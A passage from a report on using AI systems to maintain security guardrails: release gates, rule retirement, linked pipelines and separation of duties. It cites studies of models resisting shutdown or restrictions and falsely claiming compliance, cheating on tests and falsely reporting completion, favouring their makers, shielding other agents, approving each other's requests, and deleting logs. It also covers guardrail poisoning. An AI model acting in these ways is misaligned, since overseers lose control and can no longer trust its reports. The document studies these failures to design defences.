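If the AI system changes the update after the tests, the fingerprint no longer matches and the release system rejects it. The people who hold the key also need to choose what is measured during the rollout. Otherwise the AI system could monitor only crashes during a guardrail update, and a guardrail that never crashed but let every attack through would reach all users.

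The authority to reverse a release also needs limits, because restoring an old version can bring back the vulnerability that the update fixed. An AI system trying to weaken a safeguard could do so just by rolling it back. AI systems could safely pause a rollout at any time, since this would only delay the update. They could also restore the version immediately before the current one, provided that this alerted an engineer at once. Going back further should require a person's approval.

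### A decline that passes every gate

A safeguard can become much worse even if every update passes a release gate, because small losses can add up. In SESG, the system that updates Sangfor's guardrail, Ming and colleagues let a new version through if it has an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and scores no more than 5 points below the previous version on any earlier threat. F1 combines precision and recall.

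Suppose each update does well on its new threat but loses 4 points on an old one.

| Version | Score on the old threat | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 95 | 4 | 4 |
| After round 2 | 91 | 4 | 8 |
| After round 3 | 87 | 4 | 12 |
| After round 4 | 83 | 4 | 16 |
| After round 5 | 79 | 4 | 20 |
| After round 6 | 75 | 4 | 24 |

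Every round passes, because the gate looks only at the third column. The effect on users could be worse than the scores suggest. If the guardrail raises no false alarms, an F1 score between 0 and 1 converts to recall as follows:

Recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

A score of 99 then means a recall of about 98%, and a score of 75 means a recall of 60%. The share of attacks that get through has risen from 2% to 40%, even though every update passed its test.

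SESG's published rounds show no lasting decline on earlier threats. The score on classical Chinese fell from 96.65 to 95.23 over three rounds, then recovered to 96.24 by the sixth. No earlier threat lost as much as one point in any round. Retraining on examples from every earlier round probably helps prevent such a decline.

Other results varied more. Ming and colleagues also tested each version on 500 classical Chinese attacks that they reproduced from a published method. This set has no harmless requests, so the formula gives the number of attacks that each version missed:

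| Version | F1 score | Attacks missed out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 93.96 | 57 |
| After round 2 | 91.66 | 77 |
| After round 3 | 97.33 | 26 |
| After round 4 | 94.63 | 51 |
| After round 5 | 93.05 | 65 |
| After round 6 | 94.03 | 56 |

There is no lasting decline here either. But missed attacks rose from 26 to 65 between the third and fifth rounds, and the change in each round was well within a 5-point limit. The guardrail also lost 4 points on one general safety benchmark in the fourth round and regained most of them in the fifth. SESG's gate wouldn't have stopped even a larger loss on that benchmark, because it checks only the new threats.

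A fixed baseline limits the total loss across updates. The gate compares each new version with the first version released to counter the same threat, and rejects it if it scores more than 5 points lower. In the example, the first update would pass with a score of 95, but the second would fail with 91. The first version is a better baseline than the highest score so far, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. As with the tests, only a person should be able to change the baseline, and they should give a written reason.

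The gate should also have separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms, because an F1 score can improve even when one of them gets worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests. A guardrail that misses 50 attacks and wrongly blocks 50 harmless requests scores 95.0. One that misses 90 attacks and wrongly blocks four harmless requests scores 95.1. The second scores slightly better but lets through almost twice as many attacks.

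### How many attacks it takes to see a small loss

Even a well-designed gate can detect a small loss only if the test is large enough. Suppose an update reduces recall from 95% to 93%. This sounds minor, but the share of attacks that get through rises from 5% to 7%, an increase of 40%. If the engineers test each version on a separate sample of attacks, the number they need for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

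Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 = about 2,200

The engineers therefore need roughly 2,200 labelled attacks for each version. SESG's six main test sets are all smaller than that, ranging from 128 attacks (on misinformation about physical harm) to 2,034. With 128 attacks per version, the engineers could reliably detect a drop from 95% only if it reached about 85% or lower.

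Testers need fewer attacks if they run both versions on the same ones and count the cases where the results differ. Suppose that for every 100 attacks, the new version misses three the old one caught and catches one the old one missed. About 800 attacks are then enough to detect the decline.

 The drawback is that the engineers have to keep using the same attacks, which become less like those of real attackers over time.

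A company that can't collect enough attacks for every update can combine the results from several updates. Testing six updates on 400 new attacks each gives 2,400 results, enough to reveal a gradual decline that no single test could detect. This works only if the company compares the later versions with the early ones, a task well suited to an ordinary program that the updating system can't change.

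### Approval by habit

Requiring a person to approve each release does little good if the person approves out of habit. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic warned that people stop paying attention when requests are constant, and it built a classifier to make some of these decisions instead.

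People also miss things more often when there is rarely anything to find. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing an update is very different from searching an image, but the result suggests that reviewers may become less reliable as AI systems improve and bad updates become rarer.

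Too many approvals also leave little time for each one. An engineer who spends five minutes on each of 200 updates a month needs nearly 17 hours to approve them all. In that time, the engineer could instead examine 16 updates for an hour each, which may be long enough to find a mistake.

Cloudflare uses an AI system to check all of its code against its engineering rules, and anything that seems to break a rule needs an additional manual review. The system can add human reviews but can't remove any. It will miss some problems, so people should still review a random sample of the code it doesn't flag.

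A company can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them an update with a known fault, in a system that can't release it. Airports similarly test security staff with images of bags containing fake weapons. If reviewers approve eight of ten faulty updates, their approval provides little protection.

### Which approvals to keep

Human approval is most valuable where a mistake would go unnoticed, could not be undone or could affect every later update. The table applies this to an AI system that maintains a guardrail.

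| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start a 1% trial of an update that passed the gate | A fixed program | Few users are affected, and the old version is ready |
| Pause a rollout | The AI system | A mistaken pause costs only time |
| Restore the previous version | The AI system, with an immediate alert | Speed matters, but the old weakness may return |
| Release a guardrail update to all users | A person | Live traffic may not reveal a loss of recall |
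| Skip the staged rollout in an emergency | Two people | A mistake would reach everyone at once |
| Change the gate, the baseline or the test attacks | A person who didn't work on the update | Every later release depends on them |
| Give the AI system new permissions | A person | The system could use them in ways nobody has tested |

Approving every full release of a guardrail wouldn't take much time. Sangfor's guardrail needed only about two updates a week, so a reviewer could spend several hours on each. Ming and colleagues mention a release review but don't explain what it involves.

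Software patches are so numerous that a company that carefully reviewed each one would leave known flaws open for longer. It could instead let a fixed program release routine patches in stages and have its reviewers check only patches that change permissions, logins or safeguards.

The reviewer should see the test program's own results, the comparison with the fixed baseline, and the list of new exceptions, and should be able to reject an update without proving it is faulty. Most reviewers will eventually just click approve if rejecting an update takes an hour of paperwork.

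## Retirement

A safeguard usually stays live until somebody decides to remove it. AI systems can do much of the review of old rules well, because it involves comparing thousands of rules with one another and with past traffic. But a company is less likely to notice a wrong deletion than almost any other mistake in maintenance.

### Why safeguards have to go

Every rule uses computing power and makes users wait while it runs. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers increased the computing its model needed by 23%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Old rules also keep raising false alarms after the threat has gone, like the rule against fake meeting minutes that still blocked honest secretaries.

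*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes the detection rules at a security operations centre, a team that watches its customers' networks for attacks. The centre had about 290,000 rules, of which about 9,000 were so noisy that analysts used them only as background information. Only 791 of the rest raised any alarm in about 13 months, and a small fraction of those 791 caused most of the wasted work. The rules that raised no alarms used computing power but took none of the analysts' time.

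Rules can also conflict. Many permission systems check their rules in order and apply the first one that matches. Suppose the first rule lets an AI agent read everything in a project folder, and a later rule forbids it to read password files. The agent can read any password file in that folder, because the system stops at the first rule. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) lists this problem, called shadowing, as one of four standard conflicts between firewall rules. An AI system that looked only at the log might suggest deleting the password rule because it never fires, when the right repair is to move that rule to the top.

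Truly redundant rules are safer to remove. *RuleGenie* (Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for overlapping rules in two public collections of detection rules, Sigma and Splunk Security Content. With GPT-4o, the system found over 90% of the redundant rules, but only about 65% of its suggestions were right. A person made the final decision. Newer models would probably do better, but precision matters more here than in threat discovery, because a wrong deletion can let attacks through for years.

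### What happens when nobody prunes

YARA identifies malware by searching files for patterns defined in rules. Security teams share these rules on GitHub. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million of them from 1,853 public repositories, but only about 94,400 were distinct.

The repositories had been inactive for a median of 782 days. Rules were typically already 4.2 years old when one repository copied them from another. Some collections run by security companies had no delay, so it isn't inevitable.

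The researchers then examined 14,595 rules that at least three repositories had adopted. The rules scored an average of 99.45 out of 100 on an automated check of their form, but in tests on real malware and harmless programs, they raised many false alarms and had low recall. People had kept copying one rule, which looks for data encoded as text, along with the good ones, although it was among the slowest and raised 1,337 false alarms.

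Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues caution that their samples were limited and that the tests don't measure absolute performance. Many public repositories are personal copies that nobody relies on, so companies may maintain their own rules better.

Maintainers rarely delete detection rules, even in well-kept collections. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced the Sigma and Splunk collections over nine years. Maintainers had deleted 283 of 4,204 Sigma rules (7%) and 345 of 2,655 Splunk rules (13%), and some of those deletions were mergers. For about a third of the rules that were at least three years old, maintainers had never changed what the rule detects.

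Refusing to hand retirement over to an AI system may therefore result in no review at all, rather than a careful review by an expert. An AI system that makes some mistakes could still be an improvement if the company can catch the worst ones.

A simple policy such as deleting old rules would be a poor substitute. At the security operations centre, 10 of 42 incidents were caught only by rules that had gone more than two years without an update. One rule, last updated in 2014, was written for malware called Zeus but caught a different infection that used similar machine-generated web addresses.

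### Rules and exceptions

A company can give an AI system more freedom to remove exceptions than to remove rules. If the system wrongly removes an exception, false alarms return and people complain, but the company may never hear about the attacks that get through when the system wrongly removes a rule.

Removing an exception usually improves protection, but not always. Suppose a rule blocks unknown downloads, with an exception for the program that installs security patches. Removing that exception would stop the patches from arriving.

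*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) tracked the exceptions in the Sigma collection over nine years. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of additions were still in force after three years. The counts are approximate because a program classified the changes, and a human check confirmed only about 83% of the additions it flagged.

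One of the rules raises an alarm when a program loads a Windows component that ransomware often uses just before it encrypts a victim's files. In October 2022 the maintainers added an exception for every program in the main Windows program folders, with a comment asking each company to replace the exception with the names of its own backup software. The exception was unchanged three and a half years later.

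Dhananjeyan and U suggest a reason for this, though they didn't test it. People review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exception prevents the alarms that would have led someone to review it. Maintainers seem to have given little weight to danger in what they reviewed, since exceptions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against an attack method as on rules backed up by others.

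An AI system could sort exceptions by how easily an attacker could exploit them. An exception for any program called "backup.exe" is easy to exploit, because an attacker can rename a file. An exception for one program in a protected system folder is much harder to exploit. Of 5,336 exceptions based on file locations, 657 were both broad and open to an attacker without special privileges, so reviewers could start with those. Another 984 were narrow and required special privileges to exploit, so reviewers could leave them alone.

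The text of an exception doesn't show whether a company still needs it. To find out, the AI system could run a second copy of the rule in shadow mode, without the exception. If the copy raises no extra alarms in a month, the software that needed the exception is probably gone. If it raises 500 a night, the company should keep the exception but may be able to narrow it.

### A million requests without a hit

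Suppose a guardrail rule has checked a million requests and never fired. If a share p of all requests are attacks that the rule would catch, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the silence:

p = about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million requests without a hit, the true rate could still be about 3 per million. A company that handles 100 million requests a month could face up to 300 attacks a month that only this rule would stop. To bring that limit down to one attack a month, it would need 300 million requests without a hit, or three months of traffic.

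The true rate may well be zero. But the formula assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate, and real attackers often work in bursts. A group might use a trick for a week and return to it a year later, so even three months without an attack can wrongly suggest that the trick has been abandoned.

Silence can also have causes other than a lack of attacks.

| Why the rule is silent | How to check |
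|---|---|
| A software update renamed the data it reads, so the rule is broken | Send a known attack through a test copy |
| Another rule or the main model stops the attack first | Replay past attacks with that layer switched off |
| Attackers have changed their disguise | Search the traffic that the guardrail let through |
| The rule deters attackers | Stop blocking for a small share of traffic and see whether they return |
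| The attack is rare or seasonal | Wait longer, or ask other companies what they see |
| The threat has gone | Rule out the other explanations |

Deleting a rule makes sense if the threat it addresses is gone, and perhaps if another layer of defense reliably stops that threat. A rule that is broken or that attackers have learned to avoid needs repair.

Wrongly deleting a rule may make the company's figures look better. Suppose an AI system deletes 50 rules that raised 2,000 alarms a month, having judged all the alarms false when 30 of them were real attacks. The engineers now see 2,000 fewer alarms a month and lower computing costs, but 30 attacks a month get through, with no record of what the deleted rules would have caught.

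### Removing a rule in stages

A company can keep that record for longer by removing rules gradually:

1. Read the written reason for the rule, and check that the reason no longer applies.
2. Send a known attack through a test copy to confirm that the rule still works.
3. Replay past attacks with the rule and without it.
4. Run the rule in shadow mode.
5. Switch the rule off but keep it, with a backup of the whole rule set.
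6. Delete it only after a further waiting period.

The reason for a rule must be written down before anyone considers removing the rule. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that learns rules for coding agents from records of their past behaviour and links each rule to the evidence behind it. The system in *Agent Gym* (2026) also stores who approved each rule, when, and for which cases. It can switch a rule off without deleting it, and it backs up all the rules before any change.

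Replaying archived attacks shows which ones the system would miss without a given rule. If the full rule set catches all 200 attacks in an archive, and the set without one rule catches 188, then detecting the other 12 depends on that rule. The archive contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so a rule may still be needed even if removing it causes no misses in replay.

An AI system can also make mistakes if it tests each rule separately and then deletes all the redundant ones in one batch. Suppose two rules catch the same 100 attacks. Removing either one alone lets none of them through, so the system marks both as redundant. If it then deletes both, all 100 attacks get through. The system should therefore repeat the replay after each removal. *AgentGuard* has a similar safeguard for merging rules. A general rule can replace a specific one only if it covers the same cases, blocks no additional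 legitimate work and keeps the specific rule's exceptions.

Replaying harmless traffic can show what needs fixing in a noisy rule, so the rule doesn't have to be deleted. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) describes a system that writes rules from network traffic and uses replay to reject bad ones before release. Replaying harmless traffic cut the false alarm rate from 0.128% to 0.006% and barely affected how well the rules detected malware.

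Shadow mode carries more risk at retirement than at deployment, because it turns off protection that the old rule was already providing. Every attack the rule records in shadow mode has got through. Where a single missed attack could be disastrous, the company should instead rely on replay and new attack tests, and keep the rule if there is any doubt about retiring it.

The company could limit the harm by using shadow mode for only 5% of its traffic. But a month of that traffic would be only 5 million requests, and even if the rule recorded no attacks in them, there could still be up to 60 attacks a month across all users. The company would need to run the test for longer to be as confident as it would be after a month of testing on all its traffic.

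Dhananjeyan and U recommend expiry or review dates for exceptions. Such dates force a decision that people would otherwise put off. An exception can lapse if nobody reviews it in time, because people will notice from the false alarms if they still need it. But a rule should stay in force until someone decides to retire it. Otherwise, protection could be lost during a busy month without anyone choosing to remove it.

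### Replacing a safeguard

Replacing a safeguard is safer than removing it, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and compare them. Sometimes they have to replace one, since a new model usually needs a new probe.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that engineers can partly predict how well a new probe will work from the model's size and the number of labelled examples. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a harmful example below a harmless one. Their predictions for larger models came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. Such predictions are useful for planning how many examples to label. But on one task the error for the largest model was only 0.056, so a prediction off by 0.02 can't replace a test.

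The development of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ shows what evidence might be needed to replace a guardrail. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, ranging from a newer implementation of the original guardrail to a two-step system that starts with a probe.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
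|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two steps | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system used about an eighth as much computing power as the two-step version, but refused about 14 more requests in every 100,000. That may be a good trade, but a person should make it knowingly. Scientists might also bear more of the false refusals, because in an earlier comparison a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

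The figures for cost and refusals came from a month in shadow mode in December 2025. That test couldn't show how well the system would withstand determined attackers, so Anthropic had people attack it for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

One vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison. At the original design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments for testers changed between rounds. Better evidence is that no tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This evidence is limited too, because paid testers also found none for the two-step version, but experts working outside the programme did.

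### When the rules restrict the model itself

Suppose a company uses a model to run its servers, limits what the model may do with 300 rules, and then asks it which rules are out of date. The model's work provides useful evidence about which rules block legitimate tasks, but every deletion would also give the model more freedom.

There is evidence that some models resist limits on themselves. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 15 models in simulated workplaces and had them make decisions about their own shutdown, monitoring or access. The models acted to keep themselves running or unrestricted in 26.4% of runs, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was highest, at 69%, when the decision was whether to give up access or computing power.

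In 43% of the cases of resistance, the model seemed to comply in conversation, but the log showed that it never took the step it had promised to take or claimed to have taken. A company should therefore inspect the rules directly and not rely on the model's report of what it changed.

The scenarios were designed to pressure the models, so these rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary maintenance. Zhang and colleagues also make no claim about the models' intentions. Some models justified their resistance by citing the task rather than their own fate. For rule maintenance, the motive may make little difference, because a model that removes a limit to complete its task leaves the same gap as one that removes it to gain more freedom.

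Models can also favour their makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) examined how 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own company's controversies than about others'. The paper found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. Detecting the bias required a large statistical comparison, and someone reading a few answers would probably have missed it.

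*Self-Attribution Bias* found that models are lenient towards their own actions. This leniency could also matter when a model decides whether a rule wrongly blocked something the model tried to do.

None of these three studies tested models on pruning rules, so it is conjecture that a model would be lenient toward itself when doing so. A model trained to be cautious might instead keep rules that a person would delete.

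A company could test whether a model is biased towards deleting rules that restrict it by showing it two versions of each rule, one that restricts the model and one that restricts an unrelated program. Suppose the model would delete 30% of the rules in the first version and 20% in the second. If each version were tested on a separate sample of rules, engineers would need about 290 rules in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test could still miss a model that was biased on only one important rule, or one that recognised the test and showed no bias during it.

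Another approach bases changes on people's judgements instead of the model's. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's safety rules with records of actions people have marked safe or unsafe, then edits the rules to fit. Some of these labels come from users approving or rejecting the agent's requests. If users approve out of habit, the system could mistake their approval for evidence that a rule is too strict. An agent could loosen its own rules by asking for permission often enough, though this too is conjecture.

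Using a different model as the reviewer would avoid the most direct conflict of interest, but that model might not be neutral. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents protected other agents they had been told to shut down.

The company can still let the model collect evidence, replay attacks and suggest which of its rules to remove. It shouldn't let the model edit those rules, and a person should approve every change that gives the model more freedom. Reviewing each of 300 rules once a year comes to about six reviews a week.

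## When AI systems run several stages together

Once AI systems handle several stages well, a company may want to link the stages, so that software finds a threat, writes a rule, tests it and releases it without a person stepping in between stages. Stages that are safe to delegate one by one may not be safe together, because later stages rely on what earlier ones recorded. If the first record is wrong, the later stages can work correctly and still leave users unprotected.

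### One missed threat

Suppose a guardrail has a rule against harmful instructions disguised as cooking recipes. Attackers switch to knitting patterns, and the AI system that searches the traffic doesn't recognise these as attacks. The mistake then passes through every stage:

1. The discovery system reports no new threat.
2. The drafting system has no confirmed threat to work on, so it writes no rule.
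3. The test set comes from confirmed threats. It contains no knitting patterns, and the next version of the guardrail passes.
4. Engineers see few alarms during the rollout, because no rule recognises the attacks.
5. The recipe rule hasn't fired for six months, so the retirement system deletes it.

Attackers can now use either disguise. A careful retirement system would first have searched the traffic that the guardrail let through, in case attackers had changed their methods. But if it used the same search as the discovery system, it would also have missed the knitting patterns.

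Suppose discovery misses 10% of threats, and each of the four later stages has an independent 90% chance of catching a threat that discovery missed. Only one threat in 100,000 would get past all five stages. If the later stages work only from discovery's output, one in ten would get past.

An AI system that ran the whole chain could also cause this failure on purpose with a single omission, without writing a bad rule or approving a faulty test.

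*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured how errors pass through a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent copied figures from company filings, the second calculated changes, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures after the first step. In one example, the second agent used a false cost of $71.2 billion to calculate "an 8.3% increase", the third wrote that costs were rising, and the reviewer approved this as sound reasoning.

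Without any checks, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report. A program that compared the finished report with the source figures only reduced this to 58.4%, but running the same program after every step reduced it to 16.2%. The first of these checks caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%.

The comparison overstates the benefit of early checks, because they passed corrections on to the next agent, while the final check could only flag errors. A company could send a faulty report back for correction. The program could also compare results with the true figures, which aren't available in a search for threats. Still, *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents that solved reasoning problems. Most of the failures that later agents couldn't repair began with a flawed plan in the first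 step.

### The UK institute's argument

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out a more general argument about joined work. They work at or with the UK AI Security Institute, and their subject is alignment research, where AI agents might one day produce most of the evidence that the next model is safe. They assume that none of these agents is scheming. Their argument runs as follows:

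1. Before releasing a new model, a developer needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it involves tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge badly in systematic ways. For example, researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these prove.
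3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgements will make mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss.
4. Even correct results can add up to a wrong assessment if they share a hidden assumption.
5. An AI system's errors are likely to be harder to find than a person's.
6. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. In alignment, a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

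A numerical example makes the fourth step clearer. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. If the papers in effect repeat one piece of evidence, they would reduce it only to 1 in 3, or about 33%.

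The paper gives five reasons for the fifth step. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers don't notice. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect, such as naming a secret test of scheming "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see the file name. Similar agents make similar mistakes. Agents also produce more work than people can read, and future agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

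This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental result, but Bowkis and colleagues cite signs of the problem in recent models. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Such failures are often easy to catch today.

Some researchers who accept the danger still expect to automate the work. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike of Anthropic hopes to build a model that people trust more than they trust themselves to do alignment research well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options." Researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark that tests whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own.

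### What carries over to security maintenance

Security maintenance gets more feedback from the world than alignment research does, so only part of the argument applies.

| Premise | Software under an AI system | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the work badly | Seldom for crashes, more often for permission errors | Often, because experts disagree about what is harmful |
| Correct results add up to false confidence | Applies | Applies |
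| AI errors are harder to find than human ones | Applies in part, since people can read a patch | Applies in part, since people can read the training examples but not what the guardrail learned |
| Nobody can safely learn from failure | Rarely applies | Applies where one missed attack could be catastrophic |

The premise about false confidence applies best here. In the knitting example, a monthly security report might list few new threats, a 99% test score and few alarms. All three results follow from the same failed search, though they look like separate reasons to feel safe. Adding more figures from that search would not make the report more reliable.

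The premise about feedback applies least here. Outside researchers report new jailbreaks, other companies publish attacks they have seen, and a company can usually repair a safeguard after it misses an attack. Over several years, this should correct many of the loop's mistakes, though unevenly, because missed attacks get much less attention than crashes. For a guardrail against help with biological weapons, waiting for a mistake to show up in the real world would be as unacceptable as it is in alignment research.

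### Loops that learn the wrong lesson

An AI system that runs several stages in a loop can make its own errors worse, even without an attacker. Some malware detectors label new files themselves and retrain on the labels they are most confident about. When malware changes, some of those labels are wrong, and the next version is trained on them. *ADAPT* (2025) calls this "self-poisoning". A guardrail that retrained on its own verdicts would run the same risk.

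The system in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reduces the risk of an early error spreading by having people first label a small number of the most informative files. The detector learns from those files before it labels the rest.

An attacker can also mislead a loop. If a guardrail learns automatically from live traffic, anyone who can send it traffic has some influence over what it learns. An attacker might try to teach it to accept a certain kind of harmful request, or to block harmless requests until customers complain and the company loosens it or switches it off. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that in one automatic update method that companies use in production, misleading examples making up 1% of the training data could cause false alarm rates of up to 100% or miss rates of up to 96%.

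Other kinds of update may be safer. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested an attempt to poison how a probe is readjusted after the model it monitors changes. The readjustment proved far less vulnerable than predicted. A company therefore has to test the update method it uses.

Sangfor's staff spend two hours confirming each threat at the start of the pipeline. For the 15 threats that arose in two months, that comes to about 30 hours, compared with at least 600 hours if staff had done all the work by hand. Checking at the start is also easiest, because staff can read 30 original examples far more carefully than the 4,000 that the agents write from them.

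Staff can still be fooled, particularly if an attacker's examples look like ordinary customer complaints. Staff could ask for examples from several unrelated customers before confirming a threat, which would make it harder for one attacker to supply them all. The check also can't help with a threat that never reaches the entrance, like the knitting patterns.

### Separation of duties

Banks and accountants use a rule called separation of duties, which says that nobody may both make and approve a sensitive change. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, notes that the rule is centuries older than computers and appears in NIST's standard list of security controls. The rule works among people because a clerk who wants to steal has to persuade a colleague to help, and the colleague has reasons to refuse.

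Two AI agents may have no such reasons. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, people can't approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other." A company that labels one copy of a model "author" and another "approver" may not have separated the judgement behind the two roles. For the rule to work among models, the company has to separate four things besides job titles.

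The first is the developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer, or built on the same base design, share more of their errors. The benefit of mixing developers is limited, as the evidence on shared blind spots showed. Gorbett and colleagues offer a useful measure of what a second model adds, the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing:

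Coverage = 1 − shared error / error rate of the more accurate model

The two models in the earlier example accept 10% and 5% of false claims. Disagreement between them would expose 90% of the better model's errors if the two models' errors were independent, but only 57% if the errors had a correlation of 0.25.

The author and the approver also need separate data. Two of Sangfor's agents work from the same description of each threat, so both can miss whatever it omits, even if they come from different developers. The test sets are more independent, because Ming and colleagues drew them mainly from real traffic and kept them apart from the training examples. When AI systems run several stages together, some tests should come from people who never see the discovery system's records, such as outside researchers or a red team, because their tests are the most likely to include cases the system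 didn't anticipate.

The author and approver also need separate credentials, the digital keys that let an agent use a system. If they share a key, either can do both jobs, and the log can't show which of them acted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also warns that attackers can steal keys that several agents share. An agent doesn't need to hold its key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a test by the developers of a security product in which agents named the service they wanted and a separate program logged in for them.

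Software can enforce the rule. The system in *ContextNest* (2026) blocks publication of a document if the person or program approving it is also its author. The check runs where the document's status changes, so altering what appears on the approver's screen doesn't bypass it. In *L3M* (2026), an agent can give permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. However, many of that system's other separations are optional, so a careless company could leave them out.

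Telling models to follow the rule isn't enough. Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval for dangerous actions, and together they still permitted 78% of those actions. Jing's design instead gives the decision to a fixed program with 17 rules, which treats a proposed action the same way whichever model proposed it. The program wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks, in a sample of only 54. At that rate, people on a maintenance team would have to deal with about one harmless task in nine. Jing didn't test whether several agents could defeat the design by colluding.

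Finally, the agents must not be able to alter the logs. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent that installs patches and can write anywhere on the company's computers. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. If the agent could only add entries to the logs, it could still have installed the patch but could not have deleted any entries.

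A log that nobody can alter may still be incomplete. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without any error message. With eight programs, 31.32% disappeared. An auditor reading the log would have seen no sign that records were missing. Having a single program write and number all the entries would prevent most of these losses and make the rest visible.

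### Three views on how much to automate

Some security specialists want to automate defense from start to finish because attackers have already done the same with their attacks. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, write that defenders can no longer assume they have time to patch after a flaw becomes known. They imagine a "self-healing network", where a company's AI agents find and patch flaws in all its software without waiting for the vendors, though they call this speculation. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wants to take defensive AI "off the leash" so that it can detect and fix threats at machine speed. An article in the trade magazine Intelligent CISO calls autonomous repair the only way to handle the large number of flaws that AI finds, as long as companies test the patches first.

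On this view, human review adds hours of delay, and the reviewer may approve nearly everything anyway. Automated defenders could also share each discovery immediately with everyone who runs the affected software. Schneier is more cautious in a later essay, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, 2026). He doubts that AI systems will patch flaws as easily as they find them, because patching takes more testing and understanding, and he expects attackers to try to poison defensive systems.

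Others would keep people involved at a few fixed points. The Australian Signals Directorate (July 2026) recommended clear approval points for higher-risk actions, a way to reverse agents' actions, and more autonomy only as evidence of safety grows. Sangfor's update process already works much like this. This approach is attractive because a few people can consider a few decisions carefully while AI systems do the hundreds of hours of work in between.

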